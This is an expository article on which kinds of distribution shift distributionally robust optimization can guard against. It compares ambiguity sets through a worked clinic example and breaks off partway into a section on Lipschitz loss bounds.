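# Which kinds of distribution shift distributionally robust optimization can and cannot protect against

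## Distribution shift and the robust objective

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for making decisions, or training machine-learning models, without knowing exactly which probability distribution the outcomes will follow. The decision-maker specifies a set of plausible distributions, then picks the decision whose expected result is best under the least favourable distribution in the set. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, attribute the name to a paper that Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye wrote half a century later.

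Planning for the worst distribution has some support in economics. In the Ellsberg paradox, which Kuhn and colleagues cite as background, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix, even though the unknown urn may offer equal or better odds. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1989 theory of maxmin expected utility turns that preference into a decision rule, which DRO also follows.

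In machine learning, the uncertain distribution is usually the one a model's cases come from after training. Those cases may differ from the training data in many ways. DRO protects against a difference only if the collection includes distributions that differ in that way, so the choice of collection largely determines which differences DRO can help with.

### Source, target and ordinary training

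Each case pairs an input $x$, such as a patient's record, with a label $y$, such as whether the patient has a disease. The training cases come from the source distribution $P$, and the cases the model is later used on come from the target distribution $Q$. Distribution shift is any difference between $P$ and $Q$.

A loss function $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ gives a number for how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ does on one case. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its expected value is the error rate. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss on the $n$ training cases:

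$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

With enough cases this average comes close to the expected loss under $P$. It carries no information about $Q$ unless $Q$ resembles $P$.

Suppose a clinic trains a model on data from patients who are 90% urban and 10% rural. The model has an error rate of 5% on urban patients and 30% on rural ones, so its average error is $0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 7.5\%$. If the clinic then takes over a country practice and half of its patients are now rural, the average error rises to 17.5%, even though the model and its error rate on each group haven't changed.

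### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors into two parts, $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$, and either can change.

Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Concept shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. For example, if doctors lower the blood-sugar threshold for diabetes, some patients get a different label for the same reading. A real shift can easily include both.

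Another way to classify shifts starts from where the data come from. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, treat the data as a mixture of domains, meaning settings such as hospitals, cameras or regions. If domain $d$ has its own fixed distribution $P_d$, then

$$P = \sum_d p_d\,P_d, \qquad Q = \sum_d q_d\,P_d,$$

and only the weights differ. In a subpopulation shift every domain in the target also occurs in the training data, but in another proportion. The clinic with more rural patients is a case of this. So is a satellite-image task in *WILDS*, where the training images covered both the Americas and Africa and a model for classifying land use reached 55.3% accuracy on the Americas against 32.8% on Africa.

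With new domains, the target's settings have no weight in the source, as when a tumour detector is trained on slides from some hospitals and then used in another. An unseen group is a kind of case missing from the training data, such as children at a clinic that has so far treated only adults. In both cases $p_d = 0$ and $q_d > 0$, and the names differ only in whether the setting or the kind of case is new. The boundaries are not always sharp. Koh and colleagues note that a target domain may be present in training but extremely rare, and their satellite task mixes both kinds of shift, with familiar regions but later years.

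The two classifications overlap. A subpopulation shift can change $P(Y \mid X)$ as well as the distribution of inputs if the input leaves out the group. Suppose that patient records omit where a patient lives, and that a certain set of symptoms is equally common in town and country. Among patients with those symptoms, 10% of urban patients and 40% of rural ones have the disease. In the source population, which is 10% rural, 13% of patients with the symptoms have the disease. In a population that is half rural, 25% do. The relationship between symptoms and disease is unchanged within each group, but anyone who looks only at records and diagnoses will measure a concept shift.

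The distinction between covariate and concept shift is not well defined for inputs outside the source's support (the region of cases to which a distribution gives positive probability). Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that a conditional probability has no definite value at these inputs, since one can fill in any label distribution there and still describe the same source. For example, if a clinic has never treated children, we can't tell from its records whether the link between symptoms and disease is "different" in children, because the records contain no such link to compare with. Chen and Xia repair the definition by pairing each target input with source inputs close to it and comparing labels across the pairs. This gives a usable number, but it depends on somebody's choice of which inputs count as close.

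### The objective and its guarantee

DRO replaces the single training distribution with an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$, the collection of distributions over which it takes the worst case:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q' \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q'}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

For a given model, the supremum is the largest expected loss over all distributions $Q'$ in the set, or the limit that the expected losses approach if no distribution attains a maximum. This is the model's worst-case value. The minimization picks the model with the lowest worst-case value.

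Most ambiguity sets contain every distribution within some distance, called the radius, of the training data, and they differ mainly in how they measure that distance. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* that when the radius is zero, the set contains only the training data's own distribution and the objective reduces to ERM. At the other extreme, Rahimian and Mehrotra observe that if the set contains all distributions on the support, DRO becomes classical robust optimization, which ignores probabilities and optimizes for the single worst outcome.

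At the clinic, let the ambiguity set contain every mixture of the two groups in which at most 30% of patients are rural. The existing model does worst at the 30% limit, with an average error of 12.5%. Suppose that a second model is available, with an error of 8% on urban patients and 15% on rural ones:

| Rural share of patients | Model with errors of 5% and 30% | Model with errors of 8% and 15% |
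|---|---|---|
| 10% (the source) | 7.5% | 8.7% |
| 30% (edge of the set) | 12.5% | 10.1% |
| 50% (outside the set) | 17.5% | 11.5% |

ERM picks the model with errors of 5% and 30% because it has the lower error in the source mix. DRO picks the other model because its worst-case error is 10.1%, compared with 12.5% for the first. If no shift occurs, the clinic did not need this protection, and its error rate is 1.2 percentage points higher than it would have been with the first model.

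The guarantee is short. If the target distribution lies in the set, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta; x, y)]\ \le\ \sup_{Q' \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{Q'}[\ell(\theta; x, y)],$$

simply because the largest value over a set is at least as large as the value at any one member. For the model that DRO picked, any clinic with up to 30% rural patients will see an average error of at most 10.1%. The inequality holds for every model, including one from ERM. What DRO adds is a search for a model that makes the right-hand side small.

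If the target lies outside the set, the inequality does not limit the loss. At a half-rural clinic, the DRO model has an error of 11.5%, above the 10.1% limit that held inside the set. It still does much better there than the ERM model, so DRO can succeed outside the set, but without a guarantee. Even inside the set, DRO is not guaranteed to beat ERM on the actual target. For example, ERM does better on the source mix, which the set contains.

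With further assumptions one can say something about targets outside the set. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, assume that the data and the loss are bounded and that the loss changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in a case. They measure distance by how far probability mass must move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. For a set $\mathcal{U}_r$ of radius $r$ around the source they prove, with high probability,

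$$\text{excess loss under } Q\ \le\ L \cdot d(Q,\, \mathcal{U}_r)\ +\ \Lambda_r\ +\ \text{terms that do not depend on } r.$$

Excess loss is a model's loss under $Q$ minus the lowest loss any model could achieve under $Q$. The distance $d(Q,\, \mathcal{U}_r)$ is measured from the target to the nearest distribution in the set, so it is zero when the set contains the target. The penalty $\Lambda_r$ is the worst-case loss of the model that is best on the source, minus that model's ordinary loss on the source. It never decreases as the radius grows. The corresponding bound for ERM includes the full distance from source to target and has no penalty.

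This is more informative than a bound that applies only inside the set, but it compares upper limits on the loss, not the losses themselves. The same paper illustrates the difference with an example in which the data are a single number $z$, which always equals 1 in the source, and the loss is $|1 - \theta z|$ for a $\theta$ between 0 and 1. ERM gives $\theta = 1$, and so does DRO for every radius below 1. Increasing the radius within that range therefore shrinks the distance term in the bound without changing the model.

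### Sampling error and real shift

Researchers use DRO to protect against sampling error, which is the difference between a finite set of training cases and the distribution they came from. They also use it to protect against a real change between the source and target distributions. The word "robust" covers both uses.

If the clinic has 100 rural records, its estimate of the 30% rural error has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. With 10,000 rural records, the standard error falls to about 0.5 points. So a set meant to cover sampling error should shrink as data accumulate. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) describe this regime, in which the radius goes to zero as the sample grows because the training data converge on the source distribution, and DRO and ERM agree in the limit.

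Adding more old records from a clinic with 10% rural patients does not bring the patient mix in the data any closer to that of a clinic with 50%. A set of distributions meant to cover that change must therefore stay the same size as the sample grows. Blanchet and colleagues describe choosing the set's size and shape as "not purely a statistical problem", since the choice also depends on how much risk the decision-maker will accept.

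Much of the theory on DRO concerns sampling error rather than distribution shift. According to Li and colleagues, most existing bounds on how well DRO generalizes require a radius that shrinks to zero as the sample grows, so that DRO protects against overfitting but not against substantial shifts. The chapter on statistical guarantees in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues also explicitly excludes results about training on one distribution and performing on another. A theorem showing that DRO generalizes may therefore assume that the source and target distributions are identical.

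Contamination, meaning errors or outliers in the training data, is another separate problem. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) describes three stages: errors corrupt the clean distribution, a finite sample is drawn from the corrupted one, and the test distribution then differs from both. Classical robust statistics tries to undo damage that happened before training, whereas DRO prepares for differences that appear afterwards. In practice, these problems occur together. Hanselle and colleagues give the example of a reward model, which learns from human judgments to score a language model's answers. The annotators see a small portion of possible prompts and disagree with one another, and users later write other kinds of prompts. Only the change in prompts is a distribution shift in the sense relevant to what DRO can and cannot protect against.

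### Two questions about any ambiguity set

The guarantee covers the target only if the set contains it, which for the clinic depends on more than the radius. The set of urban and rural mixtures contains a target with 25% rural patients, but not one in which doctors have changed the diagnostic threshold or in which children arrive. Raising the limit on rural patients from 30% to 100% would not help with either change, since every distribution in the set would still mix the same two groups, labeled the same way as before.

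Enlarging the set can bring the target inside it, but the other distributions in the set also matter, because adding distributions can never lower a model's worst-case value. *Welfare at Risk* (2025), a study of robust bounds for evaluating policies, calls the resulting loss of precision the "price of robustness" and reports no exception in its numerical checks as the radius grew. If the clinic's set contains every possible distribution of patients and labels, it includes the target. It also includes a distribution made up entirely of cases the model gets wrong, so the worst-case error is 100% for any model that can make a mistake. The guarantee then holds for every model but is useless, and the objective gives good and bad models the same value.

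## Shifts in the mix of cases already seen

When the clinic takes on more rural patients, it still sees the same kinds of patient, only in different proportions. A single number for each case describes a shift like this. It is the density ratio

$$w(x,y) = \frac{dQ}{dP}(x,y),$$

or how many times as common the case is in the target as in the source. If the rural share rises from 10% to 40%, the ratio is 4 for rural patients and $0.6/0.9 \approx 0.67$ for urban ones. The model's error rises from 7.5% to $0.6 \times 5\% + 0.4 \times 30\% = 15\%$. In general, the expected loss in the target is a reweighted average over the source:

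$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell].$$

Several common ambiguity sets consist of the distributions reachable by reweighting the source within some limit. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe training with such a set as a game. An adversary chooses weights to maximize the model's average loss, and the learner looks for the model that does best against that adversary.

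### Limits on the density ratio

An f-divergence puts a price on ratios that differ from 1 and averages the price over the source:

$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[f(w)\big], \qquad f \text{ convex},\ f(1) = 0.$$

The choice $f(t) = t \log t$ gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence. An f-divergence ball of radius $r$ contains every $Q$ with $D_f(Q \,\|\, P) \le r$. For the clinic's move from 10% to 40% rural patients, the two divergences are

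$$\chi^2 = 0.1\,(4-1)^2 + 0.9\left(\tfrac{2}{3}-1\right)^2 = 1.0, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = 0.4 \ln 4 + 0.6 \ln \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.31,$$

so a ball covers the shift if its radius is at least that large.

The bounded-ratio set also limits the density ratio, but does so directly. For a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, it contains every $Q$ whose density ratio is at most $1/\alpha$. The largest ratio in the clinic's new mix is 4, so the set contains that mix when $\alpha$ is at most 0.25.

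More intuitively, this set consists of every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the source. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, prove that the two descriptions are equivalent. If $Q$ is a subpopulation with share $\alpha$, then $P = \alpha Q + (1-\alpha)Q'$, where $Q'$ is the distribution of everyone else. Since $Q'$ cannot be negative, $\alpha Q$ never exceeds $P$, and the ratio never exceeds $1/\alpha$. Conversely, if the ratios for $Q$ are at most $1/\alpha$, then $Q' = (P - \alpha Q)/(1-\alpha)$ is non-negative and sums to 1, so it is a valid distribution for everyone else.

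The worst-case loss over the bounded-ratio set is the average loss among the worst-off share $\alpha$ of cases. Finance calls this quantity the conditional value at risk. It equals

$$\inf_{\eta}\ \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell - \eta)_+\big] \Big\},$$

where $(\ell - \eta)_+$ is the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold $\eta$, or zero if it does not. The formula replaces a search over distributions with a search over one number.

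A "subpopulation" here can be any part of the source. For example, the worst-off quarter of the clinic's patients need not share an age, a place of residence or any other trait a doctor would recognize.

### Mixtures of labelled groups

Group DRO requires somebody to name the groups in advance. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define its ambiguity set as all mixtures of $m$ training groups:

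$$\mathcal{U} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \ :\ q_g \ge 0,\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1 \Big\}.$$

Training requires a group label for every case, but the finished model can work without one. The uncertainty set has no radius and doesn't depend on each group's share of the training data, so it includes a target made up entirely of a group that is 1% of that data.

Let $L_g$ be the model's expected loss on group $g$. The loss on a mixture is then $\sum_g q_g L_g$, a weighted average of the group losses. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when the worst group gets all the weight. Therefore

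$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \max_g L_g,$$

and the training algorithm only has to keep track of the group losses. The clinic's existing model has a worst-case error of 30% under this set, and the alternative model, with errors of 8% and 15%, has a worst-case error of 15%. Group DRO picks the alternative, which will then have an error of at most 15% in any mix of the two groups, including an all-rural practice.

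The argument relies on the loss being an average over cases. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) points out that a ratio of two expectations is not linear in the mixture, so the proof does not carry over. The conclusion still holds for a single ratio with a positive denominator, because the mixture's ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, though with different weights. The conclusion can fail for measures that compare cases across groups. Suppose a risk score ranks ill patients above healthy ones within each group, but gives healthy rural patients higher scores than ill urban ones. The score then makes ranking errors in a mixture of the two groups that it does not make in either group alone.

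A designer can also restrict the mixtures. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) lets the adversary reweight whole groups but uses an f-divergence to penalize departures from equal weights. For the clinic, equal weights would mean a population that is half rural, compared with 10% rural in the training data.

### Reweighting groups and reweighting patients

The three limits on density ratios behave quite differently, even when each is just loose enough to admit the clinic's 40% rural target. The table shows the existing model's worst error under each limit, and how common a condition could become if 1 in 10,000 source patients has it.

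| Set | Size needed to cover the target | Worst error, reweighting whole groups | Worst error, reweighting individual patients | Largest possible share of the rare condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded ratio | $\alpha = 0.25$ | 15% | 30% | 0.04% |
| Chi-square ball | $r = 1.0$ | 15% | 33.8% | 1.0% |
| Kullback-Leibler ball | $r \approx 0.31$ | 15% | 35.1% | 5.8% |

The last column matters if the concern is a small group growing quickly. The bounded-ratio set allows every group to grow by a factor of at most 4. The other two sets limit only an average, and a large ratio on a tiny group adds little to that average, so they allow the rare condition to become about 100 or 580 times as common.

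The gap between the two error columns comes from letting the adversary choose patients one at a time. In the bounded-ratio set, the worst quarter of patients contains all of the 7.5% whom the model gets wrong, plus 17.5% whom it gets right, so the error in that quarter is $7.5/25 = 30\%$. (It equals the rural error only by coincidence.) A real clinic is unlikely to receive this population, since it would have to attract patients because the model misdiagnoses them.

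For the chi-square ball one can say exactly where the extra error comes from. A formula for the divergence that Kuhn and colleagues prove implies that every $Q$ in a ball of radius $r$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + \sqrt{r\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}.$$

Each patient's loss is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 26.3 percentage points, which gives $7.5 + 26.3 = 33.8\%$. An adversary who can change only the urban-rural mix can exploit only the spread between the two group averages, which has a standard deviation of 7.5 points and gives $7.5 + 7.5 = 15\%$. About 92% of the variance in the losses lies within the groups, so this adversary can't exploit it.

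This over-coverage also affects which model DRO picks. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and only whole groups reweighted, the existing model's worst-case error is 15% and the alternative's is 10.8%, so DRO switches to the alternative. When individual patients can be reweighted, the worst-case errors are 30% and 34.8%, so DRO keeps the existing model. Hu and colleagues prove that, for f-divergence balls under this loss, DRO prefers the model with the lower average error.

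Larger shifts widen the gap. An all-rural clinic has a density ratio of 10, so $\alpha$ must fall to 0.1. The existing model's worst-case error over individual patients then rises to 75%, while its error at the all-rural clinic is 30%. This is why Sagawa and colleagues use groups. They argue that a divergence ball covers a wide range of shifts but can lead to overly pessimistic models optimized for implausible distributions.

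### Changes inside a group

Group sets avoid much of this pessimism because they contain fewer distributions. As *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) explains, group DRO searches over weighted combinations of the given group distributions. The composition of each group stays the same as in training.

Suppose the alternative model's 15% rural error is an average of 10% for patients under 65, who make up 80% of the rural group, and 35% for older patients. At a practice where 60% of the rural patients are older, the rural error is 25%. If half of that practice's patients are rural, its overall error is 16.5%, which exceeds group DRO's 15% bound. The bound covers every mixture of the original two groups, but this practice's population isn't one of them because the age mix within its rural group is different.

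A bounded-ratio set can contain changes like this. If the rural share stays at 10% and the older part of the rural group grows from 20% to 60%, older rural patients rise from 2% to 6% of the clinic's patients. That is a ratio of 3, within the limit of 4 at $\alpha = 0.25$. The urban-rural group set excludes this population at any setting, even though the change is fairly mild.

Splitting the rural group by age would bring the new population into the uncertainty set, but someone has to suspect that age matters and record it, and each split leaves fewer cases per group. Sagawa and colleagues report large gains in worst-group accuracy on three datasets. One of them, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training images, but its smallest group, waterbirds photographed against land, has only 56. An error rate of 30% measured on 56 independent test cases would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

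### Reweighting inputs only

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong wanted to protect subpopulations not identified in the data, without the pessimism of reweighting individual cases. Their method, marginal DRO, lets the adversary reweight inputs but not labels. In the usual version, which they call joint DRO, the weights can depend on both.

In the previous section's example, 13% of patients with a certain set of symptoms have the disease. If records show nothing else, the best a model can do is call all of these patients healthy, with an error of 13%. Suppose the source consists entirely of them. A joint adversary with ratios of up to 4 can overweight the ill patients until the error is 52%. This makes the disease four times as common among people with identical records, which is a concept shift. A clinic that expects only its mix of records to change does not need to prepare for that population.

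Marginal DRO replaces each case's loss with the conditional risk, the average loss over all cases that share the same input:

$$\sup_{Q_X\,:\ dQ_X/dP_X\, \le\, 1/\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q_X}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(\theta; x, Y) \mid X = x\big] \Big].$$

With only one kind of record, the worst case stays at 13%. More generally, Duchi and colleagues show that the joint objective is the larger of the two unless the input determines the label.

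A regression line through the origin illustrates the difference between joint and marginal DRO. In 85% of the data, the input is positive and the label is noisy. In the other 15%, the input is negative and the label has no noise, but a line that fits the majority slopes the wrong way for this minority. ERM fits the majority and has an average loss of 1 on the minority, against about 0.8 on the majority. Joint DRO puts weight on the examples with the highest losses, many of which are in the majority and come from noise that no line could remove. Marginal DRO averages out the noise first, then puts weight on inputs with a high expected loss, which include both positive and negative ones.

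One can rarely observe the conditional risk. If $n$ inputs each come with $m$ independent labels, one can average each input's labels, and Duchi and colleagues prove an estimation error of order $1/\sqrt{\min(m,n)}$. This is possible when several people annotate the same sentence, but not with patient records, which each come with only one outcome.

When each case has only one label, they assume that the conditional risk is smooth, meaning that the expected loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs. The procedure can then learn about one patient's expected loss from similar patients. In practice, it limits how much the adversary's weights on two cases can differ, and the limit is tighter when their inputs are closer. At $L = 0$, all weights are equal and the method becomes ERM. As $L$ goes to infinity, each case gets its own weight and the method becomes joint DRO. The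 user has to choose $L$, usually with held-out data.

Even with smoothness, estimation is hard in high dimensions. In the version that Duchi and colleagues mostly use, the proven bound on the error shrinks like $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ for $d$-dimensional inputs. With 10 dimensions, halving that bound takes $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ times as much data. They suspect the rate is too pessimistic, and they prove that in any dimension the estimate is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, up to an error of order $n^{-1/4}$.

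Marginal DRO also requires the relation between inputs and labels to stay fixed, so it does not protect against some changes in the mix of patients. If the records omit where patients live, a larger rural share raises the disease rate among patients with the same symptoms, and marginal DRO's reweighting cannot produce that change. Duchi and colleagues offer an extension for unrecorded variables whose effect on the expected loss has a known limit. As that limit grows, the extension approaches joint DRO.

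Their first experiments used simulated data based on the regression example, where they could compute the true worst-case loss. They trained for subpopulations of at least 30% and measured the loss on the worst 5%. With up to 10 dimensions, marginal DRO was substantially better than ERM and joint DRO from about 500 samples. With 50 dimensions, it needed more than 1,000 samples to beat both. Changing the size of the test group did little harm, and the loss stayed within 1.2 times that of a model built with knowledge of the true groups.

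A second experiment used word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity, so the average rating could stand in for the expected label. All the methods had a low average error, but on roughly the hardest 5% of test pairs, ERM did little better than random guessing. Joint DRO cut the error on those pairs by nearly half, and marginal DRO cut it further. This is good evidence that the method protects against the shifts it was designed for, because the test groups were subpopulations of the kind that the ambiguity set contains.

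The results on real people's outcomes are weaker. Duchi and colleagues used COMPAS, a dataset of people convicted of crimes, to predict who would commit another crime after release. They split the test data in seven ways, for example by age, race or sex, and measured the error on the worse side of each split, averaged over 100 random divisions into training and test data. ERM's error ranged from 37.5% to 44.6%. Every version of joint DRO did worse than ERM on every split, by 1.2 to 10.9 percentage points. Marginal DRO with $L = 0.001$ ranged from 2.6 points better than ERM to 0.4 points worse, and it beat ERM by more than the reported margin of error on six of the seven splits.

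Those gains are small next to error rates near 38%. The paper's text also reports that the largest gain, 3%, was on the split between young and old, but its table shows the 2.6-point gain on a racial category and a slight loss in the column for young people. The larger setting, $L = 0.01$, did worse than $L = 0.001$ on all seven splits. On this dataset, marginal DRO worked better when its weights were closer to ERM's equal weights.

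In another experiment, models learned to predict wine quality from chemical measurements of red wines and were then tested on white wines. Marginal DRO beat both other methods over a wide range of $L$. But white wines are not a subpopulation of red wines, so the guarantee doesn't explain the result.

### Cases with no probability in the source

Reweighting can make a rare kind of case common, but it can't add a kind that is missing from the source. If the clinic has treated only adults, children have probability zero in the source, and multiplying by any weight leaves it at zero. A bounded-ratio set therefore excludes any target with children at every positive $\alpha$. Group DRO also excludes it if all the training groups consist of adults.

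For f-divergence balls, the answer depends on how $f$ treats very large ratios. Kuhn and colleagues use a general definition of the divergence that allows for cases outside the source's support. Under this definition, each unit of probability placed on such cases adds

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{f(t)}{t}$$

to the divergence. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence this limit is infinite, because $f(t)/t = \log t$. It is infinite for the chi-square divergence as well. A ball of either kind contains only distributions that are absolutely continuous with respect to the source, meaning that they give zero probability to everything the source gives zero probability. Increasing the radius makes no difference as long as it stays finite.

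If the source contains even a few members of the group, a divergence ball can include the target, but the ball has to be very large. Suppose 1 in 10,000 source patients is a child, and children make up 20% of the target. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is then about 1.34, and the existing model's worst-case error over a ball of that radius is about 73%. The chi-square divergence is about 400, and the worst-case error is 100% for any chi-square ball with a radius above 12.3.

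Some f-divergences have a finite limit. Kuhn and colleagues list several:

- The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.
- The reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, also called the likelihood or Burg-entropy divergence, which swaps the places of $P$ and $Q$.
- The Neyman chi-square divergence, which swaps them in the chi-square divergence.
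- The Cressie-Read divergences with a parameter between 0 and 1.

Suppose the source has no children and the target is 20% children, with the adults otherwise unchanged. The total variation distance is then 0.20, the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence is about 0.22 and the Neyman divergence is 0.25, all of which are modest radii.

Such a ball contains the new population and many others. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) observes that with Burg entropy, the amount of probability that can move to a new region depends on the radius and not on how extreme the region is. The same is true of total variation, so a population with 20% children is exactly as far from the source as one in which 20% of the records contain impossible blood pressures. At a total variation radius of 0.20, the existing model's worst-case error is $7.5 + 20 = 27.5\%$. This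 bound holds for the clinic with children, but only because it allows for the model being wrong about every child. If the loss is unbounded outside the source's support, the worst case is infinite at any positive radius.

Many papers rule out new cases even with these divergences. According to Kuhn and colleagues, work on DRO often uses a restricted set that Aharon Ben-Tal and co-authors introduced in 2013, which adds absolute continuity as a separate condition. Most of the literature on total variation adds this condition, and Hu and colleagues include it in their definition for all f-divergences. Readers therefore can't tell from the divergence's name alone whether a set contains unseen cases.

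A restricted set centred on the training data instead of the source distribution contains only reweightings of the training records. If the records include continuous measurements such as blood pressure, the next rural patient will almost certainly have a combination of values that no earlier patient had, and every distribution in the set gives that combination zero probability. The set therefore doesn't contain even the source distribution. A guarantee for new patients also requires showing that the worst case over the training records is close to the worst case around the source, as the convergence theorem of Duchi and colleagues does for marginal DRO.

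## Small changes to individual cases

Suppose the clinic recalibrates its blood-pressure monitor and every reading rises a little. The patients are the same, but almost none of their new records match an old record exactly. Reweighting the old records can't produce the new ones, however loose the limit on the weights. To cover this shift, the ambiguity set has to let the records themselves change. Wasserstein sets allow this but limit how far the records move on average.

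### Transport costs and the ball

The transport cost $c(z, z')$ is the price of moving one unit of probability from case $z$ to case $z'$. Leaving a case where it is costs nothing. A transport plan $\pi$ is a full list of how much probability moves from each case in $P$ to each case in $Q$, and the distance between the two distributions is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_c(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi \in \Pi(P,Q)} \mathbb{E}_{(z,z') \sim \pi}\big[c(z,z')\big].$$

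If $c$ is an ordinary distance, this is the type-1 Wasserstein distance. The type-$p$ distance averages the $p$-th powers of the distances and takes the $p$-th root, so long moves count for more. As $p$ grows, it approaches the type-$\infty$ distance, which is the longest move in the best plan. A Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ contains every distribution within distance $r$ of its centre.

In this example, blood pressure is measured in standard deviations, and the source readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0. Recalibration adds 0.5 to every reading. The plan that matches each reading to its recalibrated value moves readings an average distance of 0.5. No plan has a smaller average, because the average reading can't rise by more than the average distance moved. The type-1 distance is therefore 0.5.

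Suppose instead that a fault in the monitor adds 5 to the readings of the 10% of patients with the highest blood pressure. The resulting distribution is at a distance of $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ from the original, so any radius that covers the recalibration also covers the fault. A radius of 0.5 also allows 1% of the readings to move by 50.

A change in the mix of patients can also be measured as a transport distance. Raising the rural share from 10% to 40% means replacing 30% of the records, all urban, with rural ones. If the replacements are on average 5 away from the originals, the average across all records is 1.5, three times the distance for recalibration. Children at a clinic that has only treated adults can also fall inside the ball, depending on how much their records differ from adults' records. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled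 Adversarial Training*, say that a Wasserstein ball allows robustness to unseen data "in a sense". The qualification matters because the unseen cases have to be close to seen ones or few in number.

### Comparison with reweighting

Kullback-Leibler divergence ranks the two monitor problems very differently. For the readings alone, the divergence of the recalibrated distribution from the source is $0.5^2/2 = 0.125$. For the fault it is about 2.13, 17 times as large, because the fault produces many readings that were extremely rare before. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) explains that the Wasserstein metric accounts for how close points are to one another, while f-divergences use only their probabilities.

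If the monitor records enough decimal places, a sample of 1,000 readings from before the recalibration shares no values with a sample of 1,000 from after it, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two samples is infinite. The divergence is also infinite between two samples that both come from before the recalibration. The type-1 Wasserstein distance between the before and after samples is still close to 0.5.

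A Wasserstein ball around the training data can therefore contain the source distribution, which a Kullback-Leibler ball usually misses, as *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes. But the ball may need a large radius. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) cite a result that the distance from the source to even the best set of $N$ points can shrink no faster than $N^{-1/m}$, where $m$ is the number of measurements per patient. With 10 measurements, halving the distance at that rate takes about 1,000 times as many patients. A ball meant to cover a real shift must also be large enough to cover this sampling error.

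*On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) defines its set of distributions using a weighted sum of a transport cost and the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the sample. Any positive weight on the divergence restricts the set to distributions over the sampled points, so it excludes the new cases that a plain Wasserstein ball would include.

### The cost of changing a label

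So far only the readings have moved. A cost that includes the label might be

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = |x - x'| + \kappa \cdot \mathbf{1}[y \ne y'],$$

where $\kappa$ is the price of changing one label. If $\kappa = 5$, a radius of 0.5 lets 10% of the labels flip. It also allows a mixture, such as flipping 5% of the labels and moving every reading by 0.25. If $\kappa$ is infinite, no labels can flip at any finite radius.

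Sinha and colleagues use infinite label costs because they want protection against changes to inputs only. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Justin and colleagues, 2025) does the same for a different reason. One of its examples is a survey used to predict homelessness, where new wording may change how people answer without changing whether they are homeless.

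An infinite label cost also fixes the frequency of each label. If 13% of source patients have a disease, then 13% of patients have it in every distribution in the ball. The ball therefore excludes a clinic with a higher disease rate, no matter how similar its individual records are to the source records.

The recalibration changes the relation between inputs and labels, because a reading of 1.5 now goes with the disease risk that used to go with 1.0. Moving a reading while keeping the diagnosis will usually change $P(Y \mid X)$, although Sinha and colleagues call their version a "covariate-shift adversary". Sun and colleagues recognize this change and describe the shift they study as a form of concept drift.

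### How far the loss can rise

Suppose the loss is Lipschitz with constant $L$, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between two cases. For any transport plan from $P$ to $Q$,

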